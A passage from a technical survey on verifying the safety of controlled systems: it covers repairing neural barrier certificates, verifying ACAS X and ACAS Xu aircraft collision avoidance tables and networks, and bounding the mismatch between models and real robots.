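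An upper bound on the slope that is too high only adds computing time, but one that is too low can make the proof false. For closed loops whose controller solves an optimization problem at each step, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests sampling many pairs of states and using the steepest slope found between the two states in any pair. The paper notes that this gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Suppose a function on the interval from −1 to 1 has slope 1 except on a stretch 0.001 wide, where it has slope 20. A random pair shows the full slope only if both points fall in that stretch, which happens about once in four million pairs. The paper's guarantee holds at a stated confidence level, and the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with the dimension.

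### Repairing a certificate after a change

A certificate covers only the unsafe states that engineers knew about when they trained it. If a rock falls onto a mining robot's route, the old certificate no longer proves safety. Training a new one can take many minutes or fail.

Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle. The box extends two obstacle widths past the obstacle on each side, so it is five times as wide as the obstacle. If the box spans a fifth of each axis in the example above, the mesh needs 10,000 points instead of 250,000 in two dimensions, and 100 million instead of 62.5 billion in four.

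Inside the box, they reuse most of an existing certificate network. Its earlier layers compute a list of features φ, and its last layer adds these up with weights $w$. A map $T$ stretches and shifts the new box onto the region where the old certificate was valid, so the new certificate is

$$B_{\text{new}}(x) = w^{T}\varphi(T(x))$$

Only $w$ is unknown. At any mesh point, each barrier condition is a linear inequality in $w$, and a linear program can solve all of them together. But the margins have to be fixed before the program has found $w$, and the steepness of the certificate depends on $w$. Lv and colleagues therefore require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most a constant $W$. The three margins are then

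$$\delta_{\text{entry}} = \delta_{\text{unsafe}} = W L_\varphi L_T\,\eta$$

$$\delta_{\text{decrease}} = W L_\varphi L_T\big(L_f(1+L_\pi) + \lambda\big)\eta$$

The first margin applies to the states where the system enters the box, the second to the obstacle and the third to the decrease condition. The third margin is the earlier formula with $W L_\varphi L_T$ as the certificate's Lipschitz constant and λ in place of 1. With $W = L_\varphi = L_T = L_f = \lambda = 1$, $L_\pi = 3$ and η = 0.002, the margins are 0.002, 0.002 and 0.01.

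The repair has up to three stages:

1. Solve the linear program for $w$ and keep the controller as it is.
2. If no $w$ satisfies all the inequalities, adjust the controller inside the box to reduce the remaining violations, and solve again. The margins have to use a value of $L_\pi$ that holds for every controller the search may try.
3. If this takes too long, retrain both networks inside the box.

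The program then checks the boundary of the box. It computes the states where the system can enter or leave the box, and proves that the combined certificate cannot turn positive as the system crosses.

Lv and colleagues introduced five obstacles, one after another, into each of four simulated systems: two from lecture notes (B1 and B2), a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. The table gives the times in seconds.

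| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14–15 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11–54 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 28–29 |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 | 83–86 |

The repair succeeded in all 20 cases, and the linear program was enough in 15 of them. Full retraining, limited to two hours per case, succeeded in only three. The paper reports that repair is 17.3 times faster, but this is an average over those three cases, whose individual ratios were 22, 26 and 3.5. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned on average 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals.

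For the mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages never succeeded when they started from the original certificate for the whole state space, but the first stage alone was enough when it started from an earlier repair. The map $T$ may be part of the reason. It stretches a small box over the whole state space, so it has a large Lipschitz constant, and all three margins grow in proportion to that constant.

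The size of the box also affects the repair. In tests with the third obstacle, a box expansion of 0.6 times the default left too little room, and the repair failed on all four systems. At 1.4 times the default, the linear program alone was no longer enough on any of them.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total and the shield took 573. Repair therefore takes less total time than the shield after about 34 runs, or about 120 for the pendulum. A shield is therefore the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears.

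All these proofs assume a discrete-time model and exact knowledge of the obstacle. The proof for several obstacles also assumes that the system never jumps directly from one repair box into another. Readers can check the theorem but not an individual repair, because Lv and colleagues do not report the values of η, $W$ or the Lipschitz constants in their experiments.

### Alternatives to a uniform mesh

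A mesh can be coarse where the margin is large. Badings and colleagues start with large cells and split only those that fail the stricter test. If a point violates the original condition without the added margin, refinement can't help, so they return the point to the learner. For the halving map with $v = |x|$, the decrease grows with the distance from zero, so cells farther from zero can be larger. Eight cells cover the states from 0.004 to 1, where a uniform mesh needs about 250. Adaptive refinement still needs valid Lipschitz constants, and it saves few cells if the margin is small almost everywhere.

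Bound propagation does not need a global constant. It passes a whole cell through the dynamics and the networks, one operation at a time, and keeps an interval that contains every possible result. It needs the networks' weights and a formula for the dynamics. The intervals do not record how quantities depend on each other, so the bounds can be loose. For the halving map and the cell from 0.2 to 0.5, the next value of $v$ lies between 0.1 and 0.25 and the current one between 0.2 and 0.5. Subtracting these intervals allows an increase of up to 0.05, although $v$ falls by at least 0.1 everywhere in the cell.

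Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each bound as a linear function of the original state. Here it gives the exact change, $-0.5x$, and proves the decrease for the whole cell. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies it to barrier functions, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using such a verifier in control. The bounds become loose with larger networks or strongly curved dynamics, and the program has to split cells again.

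A satisfiability solver searches for a state that violates the condition, so it needs no mesh or margin. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. The solver needs exact formulas for the dynamics and both networks. If these include trigonometric functions, it also needs a tolerance, as in the method of Gao and colleagues in an earlier section. The difficulty depends mainly on the size of the networks. Each hidden unit of the common ReLU type is either on or off, so the 64-unit controller in the 2017 pendulum experiment has up to $2^{64}$ combinations. The networks of Žikelić and colleagues have 256 hidden units each, and the decrease condition uses the certificate twice. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. Random disturbances make the problem harder because the condition then contains an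 average over the noise.

The examples so far are small. Berkenkamp's pendulum and the three systems of Žikelić and colleagues have two state variables each. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also applied bound propagation to a randomly disturbed pendulum. The solver of Kim and colleagues, from the section on shields, handled a whole set of lidar distances at once, but it checked safety rules rather than a neural certificate.

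That 2024 paper and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also remove the time step. Their certificates limit the average rate at which $V$ changes at each moment, so the guarantee covers the motion between decisions. The 2026 paper trains the controller and the certificate together because many existing controllers cannot be certified.

### What a certificate has to state

To check that a proof on a mesh holds for the continuous state space, a reader needs the following:

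- **Domain.** The set of states that the mesh covers, and a proof that the system cannot leave it. Outside the domain the certificate can take any value, so a state that leaves it has to count as unsafe.
- **Mesh.** The greatest distance η from any state to the nearest mesh point, and how the authors measure distance. Confusing the two measures above makes η wrong by a factor of four in four dimensions.
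- **Constants.** The values of $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$, the region where each holds, and whether each is a proven upper bound or an estimate from samples. With bound propagation or a solver, the formulas and the tolerance take their place.
- **Margin.** The smallest margin at any mesh point, next to the required $L\eta$. If these are 0.0101 and 0.0100, an error of 2 per cent in one constant invalidates the proof, and rounding in the deployed network may do so as well.
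- **Time step.** The interval between decisions, and the extra margin or reachable tube that covers the motion within it.
- **Disturbance set.** The range of disturbances or the distribution of the noise. For a probabilistic certificate, this includes whether successive disturbances are independent, since a gust of wind that lasts for several steps can break the decrease condition even if each step's distribution is correct.

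## Aircraft collision avoidance: a grid-based design checked in continuous space

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, ACAS X issues an advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or turn. Engineers compute the advisories on a grid, but the aircraft fly in continuous space.

### An optimized table

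*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how engineers design these systems. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The engineers discretize these variables, then work backwards from the end of the encounter to compute a score for every advisory in every state.

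A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because needless alerts distract pilots. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the surrounding grid points and issues the advisory with the highest resulting score.

The engineers optimized this table, but that does not prove it safe. If the optimization penalizes a collision 10,000 times as heavily as an advisory, for example, the optimal table leaves out any advisory that lowers the probability of a collision by less than 1 in 10,000. In some states just before a collision, the best action is to issue no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would help. Confidence in the system comes mainly from simulations and flight tests. The flight tests for ACAS Xa included 279 scripted encounters.

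### Safe regions in continuous space

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first examined in which states each advisory is safe, without using the table. Their hybrid model has two aircraft, the ownship, which carries ACAS X, and the intruder. Both fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the intruder also keeps its vertical speed constant. The ownship's pilot follows each advisory by accelerating at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

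Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Let $h_n(t)$ be the lowest height that the ownship can have reached after a time $t$ if the pilot complies. For an intruder at distance $r$ and relative height $h$ that approaches at speed $r_v$, the advisory is safe if

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_n(t) - 100 \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

By the time the aircraft are close horizontally, the ownship is more than 100 feet above the intruder. From level flight, the ownship reaches the required climb rate of 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder is at the same altitude and approaches at 500 feet per second, the advisory is therefore safe when the intruder is at least about 3,280 feet away.

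A pilot who reacts late needs much more room. Jeannin and colleagues allow the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction, at up to a third of gravity, before reacting. With a three-second delay, the ownship can first sink by more than 70 feet, and the safe distance in this example grows to about 9,030 feet.

The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof that no near mid-air collision can occur if every advisory is safe in this sense when ACAS X issues it. The proof covers all moments and all states in the model, and it holds however many times ACAS X changes its advisory. The researchers also replaced "for every $t$" with equivalent explicit inequalities to make the condition easy to test.

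### The comparison with the table

The third step was to look up the best advisory at every grid point of a 2015 version of the table, called run 13, and test whether it was safe. The grid has 45 values for relative altitude, 25 for each vertical speed, 33 for the previous advisory and the pilot's response to it, 101 for distance, 187 for closing speed and 37 for angle:

$$45 \times 25 \times 25 \times 33 \times 101 \times 187 \times 37 = 648{,}591{,}384{,}375$$

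With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 15.2 billion of these points, or 2.3 per cent, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory fails the safety condition but some other advisory meets it. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points where no advisory meets the condition, so they are not all safe.

A longer version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counts the two groups separately. It reports 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion points with no safe advisory, among states with no earlier advisory in force and under the same delay and acceleration limit. The number of counterexamples is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a longer delay can even reduce it by making the alternative advisories unsafe too.

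One counterexample comes from a second comparison, in which the pilot reacts at once. The intruder is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet above the ownship. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, the ownship is climbing at the same rate, and the horizontal distance between them shrinks by 180 feet per second. If neither changes course, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally. Ten seconds later, the ownship passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

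The table's advisory is "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys levels off 155 feet higher. The intruder descends 1,111 feet in 22 seconds and passes 67 feet below the ownship, a near collision that would not have happened without the advisory.

The same advisory would have been right if the aircraft had met horizontally after 12 seconds, because levelling off would then have kept them 445 feet apart. This fits the main cause Jeannin and colleagues found, an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table. As a result, the ACAS X developers began to improve the timing estimates. According to the 2016 paper, they had also found a case of this kind through simulation.

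### Why many counterexamples are false alarms

The safety condition assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary, to avoid disturbing the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a collision. Assuming the pilot responds to the first advisory after three seconds and to the second after five, this condition left 278 million counterexamples, compared with 14.95 billion under the first condition.

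Some of these look serious. In one, with slightly longer delays, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 300 feet above it and descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The intruder would then catch up even if the ownship followed the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 feet per minute. An early climb would have prevented the conflict.

Others are still false alarms, because the proved regions are smaller than the true ones. The condition must also allow for the worst acceleration during the delay, which a real pilot may never choose.

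The assumption of straight flight can cause false alarms too. A predicted collision may depend on an aircraft continuing a steep climb when it would normally level off. But an advisory that is safe against an intruder flying straight may be unsafe if the intruder turns.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces this assumption with a game in which the intruder chooses its manoeuvres within given limits. The paper proves conditions under which the ownship always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The intruder has to be less manoeuvrable than the ownship, because otherwise it could chase the ownship into a collision.

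### Between the grid points

The safe regions hold throughout the continuous model, but the comparison tested the table only at its grid points. Jeannin and colleagues accordingly call it a thorough test, "but not a verification". In flight, the aircraft are almost always between grid points, where the interpolated scores can favour an advisory that is best at none of the surrounding corners. This can happen even with a single variable:

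| Advisory | Score at left corner | Interpolated score halfway | Score at right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Level off | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Climbing scores highest at the left corner of the cell and descending at the right, but levelling off scores highest in the middle 40 per cent. Both corners pass the test if climbing is safe at the left and descending is safe at the right, even if levelling off in the middle leads to a collision.

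If one advisory scores best at every corner of a grid cell, it also scores best everywhere inside, because interpolation averages every advisory's corner scores with the same weights. Jeannin and colleagues say that checking the corners is then enough. This also requires the safe region to contain the whole cell whenever it contains the corners, which a region with curved boundaries may not do.

For other cells, they propose a conservative test that flags a cell if the same advisory is best somewhere in it and unsafe somewhere in it, even if those regions do not overlap. An analyst can then split the flagged cells and test the parts. Like the covering rule, this test can cause false alarms but cannot miss an unsafe advisory.

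Another of their proposals avoids the grid. ACAS X could check its final advisory against the safe region for the current state and replace any advisory that fails. This shield works between grid points because the safe regions are defined by formulas that apply to any state. It would also cover the adjustments that ACAS X makes after interpolation, for example to avoid descents near the ground. But the guarantee would still depend on accurate measurements and on the assumptions about how both aircraft fly.

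### Rounding as part of the controller

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also issues turn advisories. Its table is about two gigabytes, too large for typical flight computers, so researchers compressed an early prototype into 45 small neural networks. The networks interpolate differently from the table between their training points, so a proof about the table does not cover them.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose to round each input before it reaches the network. If $q$ is the rounding function and $f$ the network, the controller becomes

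$$f^q(x) = f(q(x))$$

The test rounds the distance to one of 32 values, each of two angles to one of 41, and each of two speeds to one of 4, so a network can receive only $32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$ different inputs. Running all of them took 0.38 seconds on a small network and 0.87 seconds on a larger one. ReluVal, a program that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger network.

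The deployed controller does round, unlike the doubling map, so the enumeration is exact. The enumeration also includes any floating-point errors if it runs on the same software as the aircraft.

These properties are about single decisions, such as whether the network commands a strong turn when an intruder is close on one side. Proving them does not show that the aircraft avoid a collision, because that depends on many decisions and on the motion between them, which is continuous even when the controller's input is rounded.

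### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extend the idea to the closed loop. They make favourable assumptions: the intruder flies straight, both speeds are constant, the sensors are perfect and the ownship follows every advisory at once. The search starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into cells by position, speed and heading, and combine each cell with each possible last advisory.
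2. Compute the set of states in which the aircraft could have been one second earlier under that advisory.
3. Round the states in this set and run the network on each rounded state. Keep only the parts of the set where the network really issues that advisory.
4. Repeat from the parts that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

If no path leads back to the start of an encounter, the closed loop with rounded inputs is safe. The rounding affects only the network's inputs, and the sets of aircraft states stay continuous.

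The first attempt used cells 500 feet wide, with steps of 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, which gave 1,267,200 cases. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the first collisions without rounding, the original networks also caused collisions.

In one case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network steers it back into that path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

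Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The search then covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. The proof failed at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and after further refinement Bak and Tran found a real collision at 964 feet per second.

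The proof applies only to a controller that rounds its inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so it would need the enlarged radius from the section on time steps to cover the moments in between.

### What random simulation misses

The networks' developers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors. Bak and Tran simulated the same number of encounters under their own ideal assumptions and repeated this 100 times. They drew the starting states evenly from the whole operating range. The speeds in the table are in feet per second.

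| Encounter | Collisions per 1.5 million simulations | Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | Fastest found by backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude throughout | 17.07 | 452 | 882 |
| Altitudes converge | 0.07 | 343 | 964 |

In the second row, 0.07 collisions per batch means about seven collisions in 150 million simulations, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. The backward search does better because it starts from collisions instead of having to find them by chance.

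These figures show that the networks can cause a collision even when the sensors are perfect and the ownship follows every advisory. The earlier simulations could not separate such collisions from the effects of noise. The figures do not measure how often collisions would happen in service, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles.

### The limit of the completeness theorem

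Bak and Tran prove that if they keep halving the rounding steps, the search eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original system. The main case is a system in which a ball of starting states follows the same sequence of advisories into a collision. Each advisory moves the states by an invertible linear map, so the ball becomes an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. Once the cells are small enough, one lies entirely inside the ellipsoid. Any path traced back from that cell starts in the ball, and replaying it produces a real collision.

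If collisions occur only at isolated points, the argument relies on computers storing numbers with finite precision. The search would then have to refine the grid to that precision, which is not practical.

The theorem does not imply that the original system is safe when the rounded one is. Suppose the network makes a wrong turn only at distances between 10,010 and 10,090 feet, and the rounded distances on either side are 9,875 and 10,125 feet. The rounding controller never makes this mistake, so the proof can succeed and end the search even though the original controller may still cause a collision.

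An error bound of the kind used for incrementally stable systems would not help, because a tiny rounding error can change the advisory. Two aircraft that start in almost the same state, flying at 1,000 feet per second, are about 2,600 feet apart after ten seconds if one continues straight and the other turns at 3 degrees per second. Engineers can instead make the guarantee apply by building the rounding into the deployed controller. Bak and Tran expect this to make its advisories slightly worse but the proof much easier.

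### A proof without rounding

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had already proved closed-loop safety for networks that do not round their inputs. It studied two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X: HorizontalCAS, which issues turn advisories, and VerticalCAS, which issues climb and descent advisories.

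The method applies the covering rule to a system controlled by a neural network. ReluVal first finds every advisory the network could issue anywhere in a cell. The method then adds the cell's successors under each advisory to the set of reachable cells. If this set stops changing without ever including a collision, the system is safe for unlimited time.

For HorizontalCAS, this took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. Bak and Tran used larger networks at the same speeds and needed only 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors (about two hours of processor time), but their result covers only rounded inputs.

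The HorizontalCAS proof guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet at every check. At these speeds the distance can change by at most 193 feet in half a second, so the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart between checks. But the proof failed when the turn rates varied slightly from their assumed values or when both aircraft had the same speed. After the networks were retrained to issue advisories more readily, the proof held for turn-rate variations of 0.2 degrees per second.

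VerticalCAS tolerated more deviation. Against an intruder in level flight, the proof allowed the pilot's acceleration to differ from its assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but then guaranteed only 101 feet of vertical separation. That margin leaves too little room for motion between checks, because the ownship can climb or descend 21 feet in half a second. With a deviation of up to 3 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation is 200 feet, which is enough.

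When Julian and Kochenderfer added a pilot delay of three seconds, collisions became reachable. The network kept reversing its advisory before the pilot had acted on the previous one. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

Like other over-approximations, the method cannot show that a system is unsafe. Bak and Tran's method can, because it replays each suspected collision on the original system.

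### Verification up to 2026

Much of the recent work on these networks is again about single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with the original ten properties and 186 test cases. Each case is limited to 116 seconds, whereas the first verifiers sometimes needed days. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network violates one of these properties. Neither paper includes the motion of the aircraft.

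Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, aim instead to make a compressed controller agree perfectly with the original table. They run the networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. The networks alone are right at 99.65 and 97.77 per cent of the points, and the stored exceptions bring both systems to 100 per cent. The complete systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, small enough for current flight computers.

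In flight, this controller rounds the state to the nearest grid point, so it matches the table exactly only on the grid. The original systems interpolate, and in the example with three advisories, a controller that rounds would never choose to level off. Christensen and colleagues leave covering the continuous states between grid points to future work. They note that an earlier version by Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement over whole boxes of states, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

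Perfect agreement with the table would not prove the controller safe, because the controller would reproduce any unsafe advisory the table contains, such as the "do not climb" advisory that Jeannin and colleagues found.

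## When the verified model differs from the deployed system

The HorizontalCAS proof in the previous section failed when the aircraft turned slightly faster or slower than the model assumed. A finer grid cannot fix this kind of error, because it only brings the abstraction closer to equations that are wrong. Engineers have to find out how far the real system departs from the equations and include that amount in the proof.

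### Model error as a disturbance

The usual method adds a disturbance $w$ of at most δ to the model's next state, as Liu does in the theorem on refining grids. A proof that holds for every such $w$ covers any machine whose next state is always within δ of the model's prediction. The cause of the difference does not matter, so δ can account for friction, a worn part and a gust of wind. For example, the map that halves the state tolerates any δ up to 0.5.

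The worn machine in the first section, whose state grows by one per cent per step instead of halving, has an error of $1.01x - 0.5x = 0.51x$ in state $x$. This error stays below the bound of 0.5 until the state reaches 0.98. From a start at 0.2, the machine stays within the bound for 160 steps and exceeds it only one step before it leaves the safe region. An engineer who tested it only near 0.2 would measure an error of about 0.1 and conclude that the proof's error bound held with a wide margin.

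If the error exceeds the bound, the proof no longer rules out harm, though harm may not occur. How severe it can be depends on the dynamics. If the halving map has an error of up to 0.51 instead of 0.5, the state still stays within 1.02 of zero. The three-cell controller for the doubling map tolerates errors of up to 0.25. Even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can, a constant error of 0.26 moves the state from 0.75 to 0.76, 0.78, 0.82, 0.90 and 1.06, after which it grows without limit.

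A safety proof cannot always allow for a large error bound δ. For example, no controller limited to the actions −1, 0 and 1 can keep the doubling map safe against errors above 0.25. If the real error is 0.3, the engineer needs a finer set of actions or a better model.

### Conformance

To justify a bound on model error, engineers compare the model with recordings of the real system. A test case fixes a starting state and a sequence of inputs, and conformance is a stated relation between what the model can do in that test case and what the real system does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three such relations, each stricter than the one above it in this table:

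| Relation | What the model must reproduce | Test on recorded data | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output, separately at each time step | Each measurement lies in the model's reachable set for that step | Safety properties of the outputs |
| Trace conformance | Every whole sequence of outputs | One choice of disturbances reproduces the entire recording | Also properties about the order of events |
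| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of states and outputs together | The model can make each recorded step from the measured state | Also properties of the internal state |

Suppose the real system outputs either 1 and then −1, or −1 and then 1, while the model outputs either 1 twice or −1 twice. At each step, both can produce the same two values, so the model is reachset-conformant. A proof that the model's output never exceeds 1 therefore also holds for the system, but a proof that it never changes sign does not, because the system's output does change sign. A check for trace conformance would have detected this difference.

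Reachset conformance is the weakest relation, but it is enough when only safety properties need to transfer. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes it as both necessary and sufficient for this purpose. Roehm, Althoff and colleagues introduced a test for it on hybrid automata in 2016, and *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies it to robots that touch objects, where each contact is a jump. The method searches for the model parameters and disturbance sets that give the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the measurements.

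Relations that compare the two systems at the same instant handle jumps poorly. If someone drops two balls from the same height a hundredth of a second apart, their velocities can briefly differ by 20 metres per second when the first one bounces, although the motions are otherwise identical. Hybrid conformance therefore allows a tolerance in time as well as in value. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, 2016) attributes this relation to Abbas and Fainekos. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) uses a definition in which every moment of one trajectory must have a moment of the other that is within the time tolerance and has an output within ε. The two balls conform with a time tolerance of 0.01 seconds and ε = 0.

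As with approximate bisimulation, a safety proof transfers to the real system if the model stays more than ε away from the unsafe set. The time tolerance matters only for deadlines. If the model always stops within 10 seconds and the time tolerance is 0.01 seconds, the proof shows only that the real ball or robot gets within ε of a stopped state in at most 10.01 seconds.

All of these tests can disprove conformance with a single measurement outside the reachable set, but no finite number of measurements inside the set can prove conformance for every test case.

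### Fitting the uncertainty to recordings

Lützow and colleagues keep the equations of a given model unchanged and widen its uncertainty until the model accounts for every recording. The unknowns are a few scaling factors, such as the greatest errors in a pendulum's torque and measured angle. For all three relations, a linear program finds the factors that make the reachable sets as small as possible.

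The program uses a linearized version of the model, so the nonlinear model needs extra uncertainty to cover the difference. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the share of new runs that satisfied simulation conformance fell to 70 per cent without this extra uncertainty when the disturbances were large. With it, the share stayed around 96 per cent.

In the simulated tests, the reachset-conformant models had reachable sets almost the same size as those of the trace-conformant models, but reproduced none of the new recordings from start to finish. The simulation-conformant models had larger reachable sets, which for the quadrotor were 1.67 times as large in each dimension.

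The method also bounds how often the fitted model will fail on a new test case. With $n$ recorded test cases and $d$ scaling factors, a new one conforms with a probability of, on average, at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}$$

For a KUKA industrial robot with 200 recordings and seven factors, this is 0.965, and about 98 per cent of new recordings conformed. But each test case is a window of only half a second. A minute of motion contains 120 such windows. If each conformed with probability 0.965, independently of the others, all 120 would conform in only 1.4 per cent of cases. (A window that doesn't conform is not an accident, but a safety proof on the model no longer covers it.)

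Lützow and colleagues took the windows from 34 recorded trajectories and smoothed the signals before using them. The bound therefore applies to smoothed signals from motions like those 34. The researchers state that the bound does not hold when operating conditions change.

### What is random and what the confidence covers

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues, sorts such guarantees by their source. Some are statistical, some use a Lipschitz constant to extend measurements to the states between them, as the mesh proofs for certificates do, and others use a known structure such as monotonicity. The survey also separates methods that first fit a model from methods that go directly from data to a proof. It says that for the first group, the mismatch between the fitted model and the true dynamics "remains difficult to quantify".

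A Gaussian process is one way of fitting a model. From measurements of an unknown function $f$, it computes a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the measurements and large far from them. The error bound has the form

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

and it holds with probability 0.99, say, if β is large enough. In the version that safety proofs usually need, $f$ is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. The 99 per cent refers to the whole data set: if engineers repeated all the measurements many times, 99 per cent of the resulting models would be correct at every state. The choice of β depends on an assumption about how rough $f$ can be, which the data cannot confirm. If a car gets new tyres, $f$ becomes a different function. The intervals are then about the old car, and they stay as narrow as before.

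Probably approximately correct abstractions use sampled transitions instead of a formula. An engineer draws random states from a cell, runs the system for one step from each, and lists the cells where it lands. If the system reaches some successor cell from one per cent of the starting cell, 300 samples will all miss that successor with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05. "Approximately" refers to the one per cent that the list may leave out, and "probably" to the 95 per cent chance that it leaves out no more than that. The starting states and any disturbances are drawn at random, and the guarantee applies only to states that come from the same distribution. If a controller keeps steering the system towards one corner of the cell, most of the states it reaches there can fall within the missing one per cent.

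Conformal prediction needs even less knowledge of the system. It uses $N$ error measurements to set a limit that the next error will not exceed with probability $1-\epsilon$. The limit is the $k$th smallest measured error, where $k$ is $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$ rounded up. This works if all $N+1$ errors come from the same source and their order does not matter, because the next error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 400 measurements and a probability of 85 per cent, the limit is the 341st smallest error.

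This 85 per cent is an average over the choice of the 400 measurements as well as the new one. An unlucky set can give a limit that stays too low every time it is used. To be 99 per cent sure that a particular set gives at least 85 per cent, the engineer must use roughly the 357th measurement instead. If the new error comes from a different source, such as a room with different furniture, it is no longer equally likely to take every rank, and neither figure applies.

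### Two robots and a measured gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the model error on real robots and used it as the disturbance. Their model was a unicycle, which moves forward and turns. The robots were small wheeled ones in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged walking robot. The procedure has four steps:

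1. Send the robot to a random place, give it a random command, and record the distance between its next state and the model's prediction.
2. Repeat this $N$ times and take the largest distance as the gap.
3. Add random disturbances up to that size to the model, and look for a controller that is safe in simulation.
4. Run the controller on the robot without further tuning.

If the gap is estimated from $N$ measurements, then with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, a new error from the same procedure is within the gap with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a gap of 0.198, which holds for 99.5 per cent of steps with 95 per cent confidence. A larger set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with that result. For the walking robot, 100 measurements gave a gap that holds for 97 per cent of steps at the same confidence. The final controllers were safe in at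 least 99 per cent of simulated runs, with 95 per cent confidence. On hardware, they succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the walking robot.

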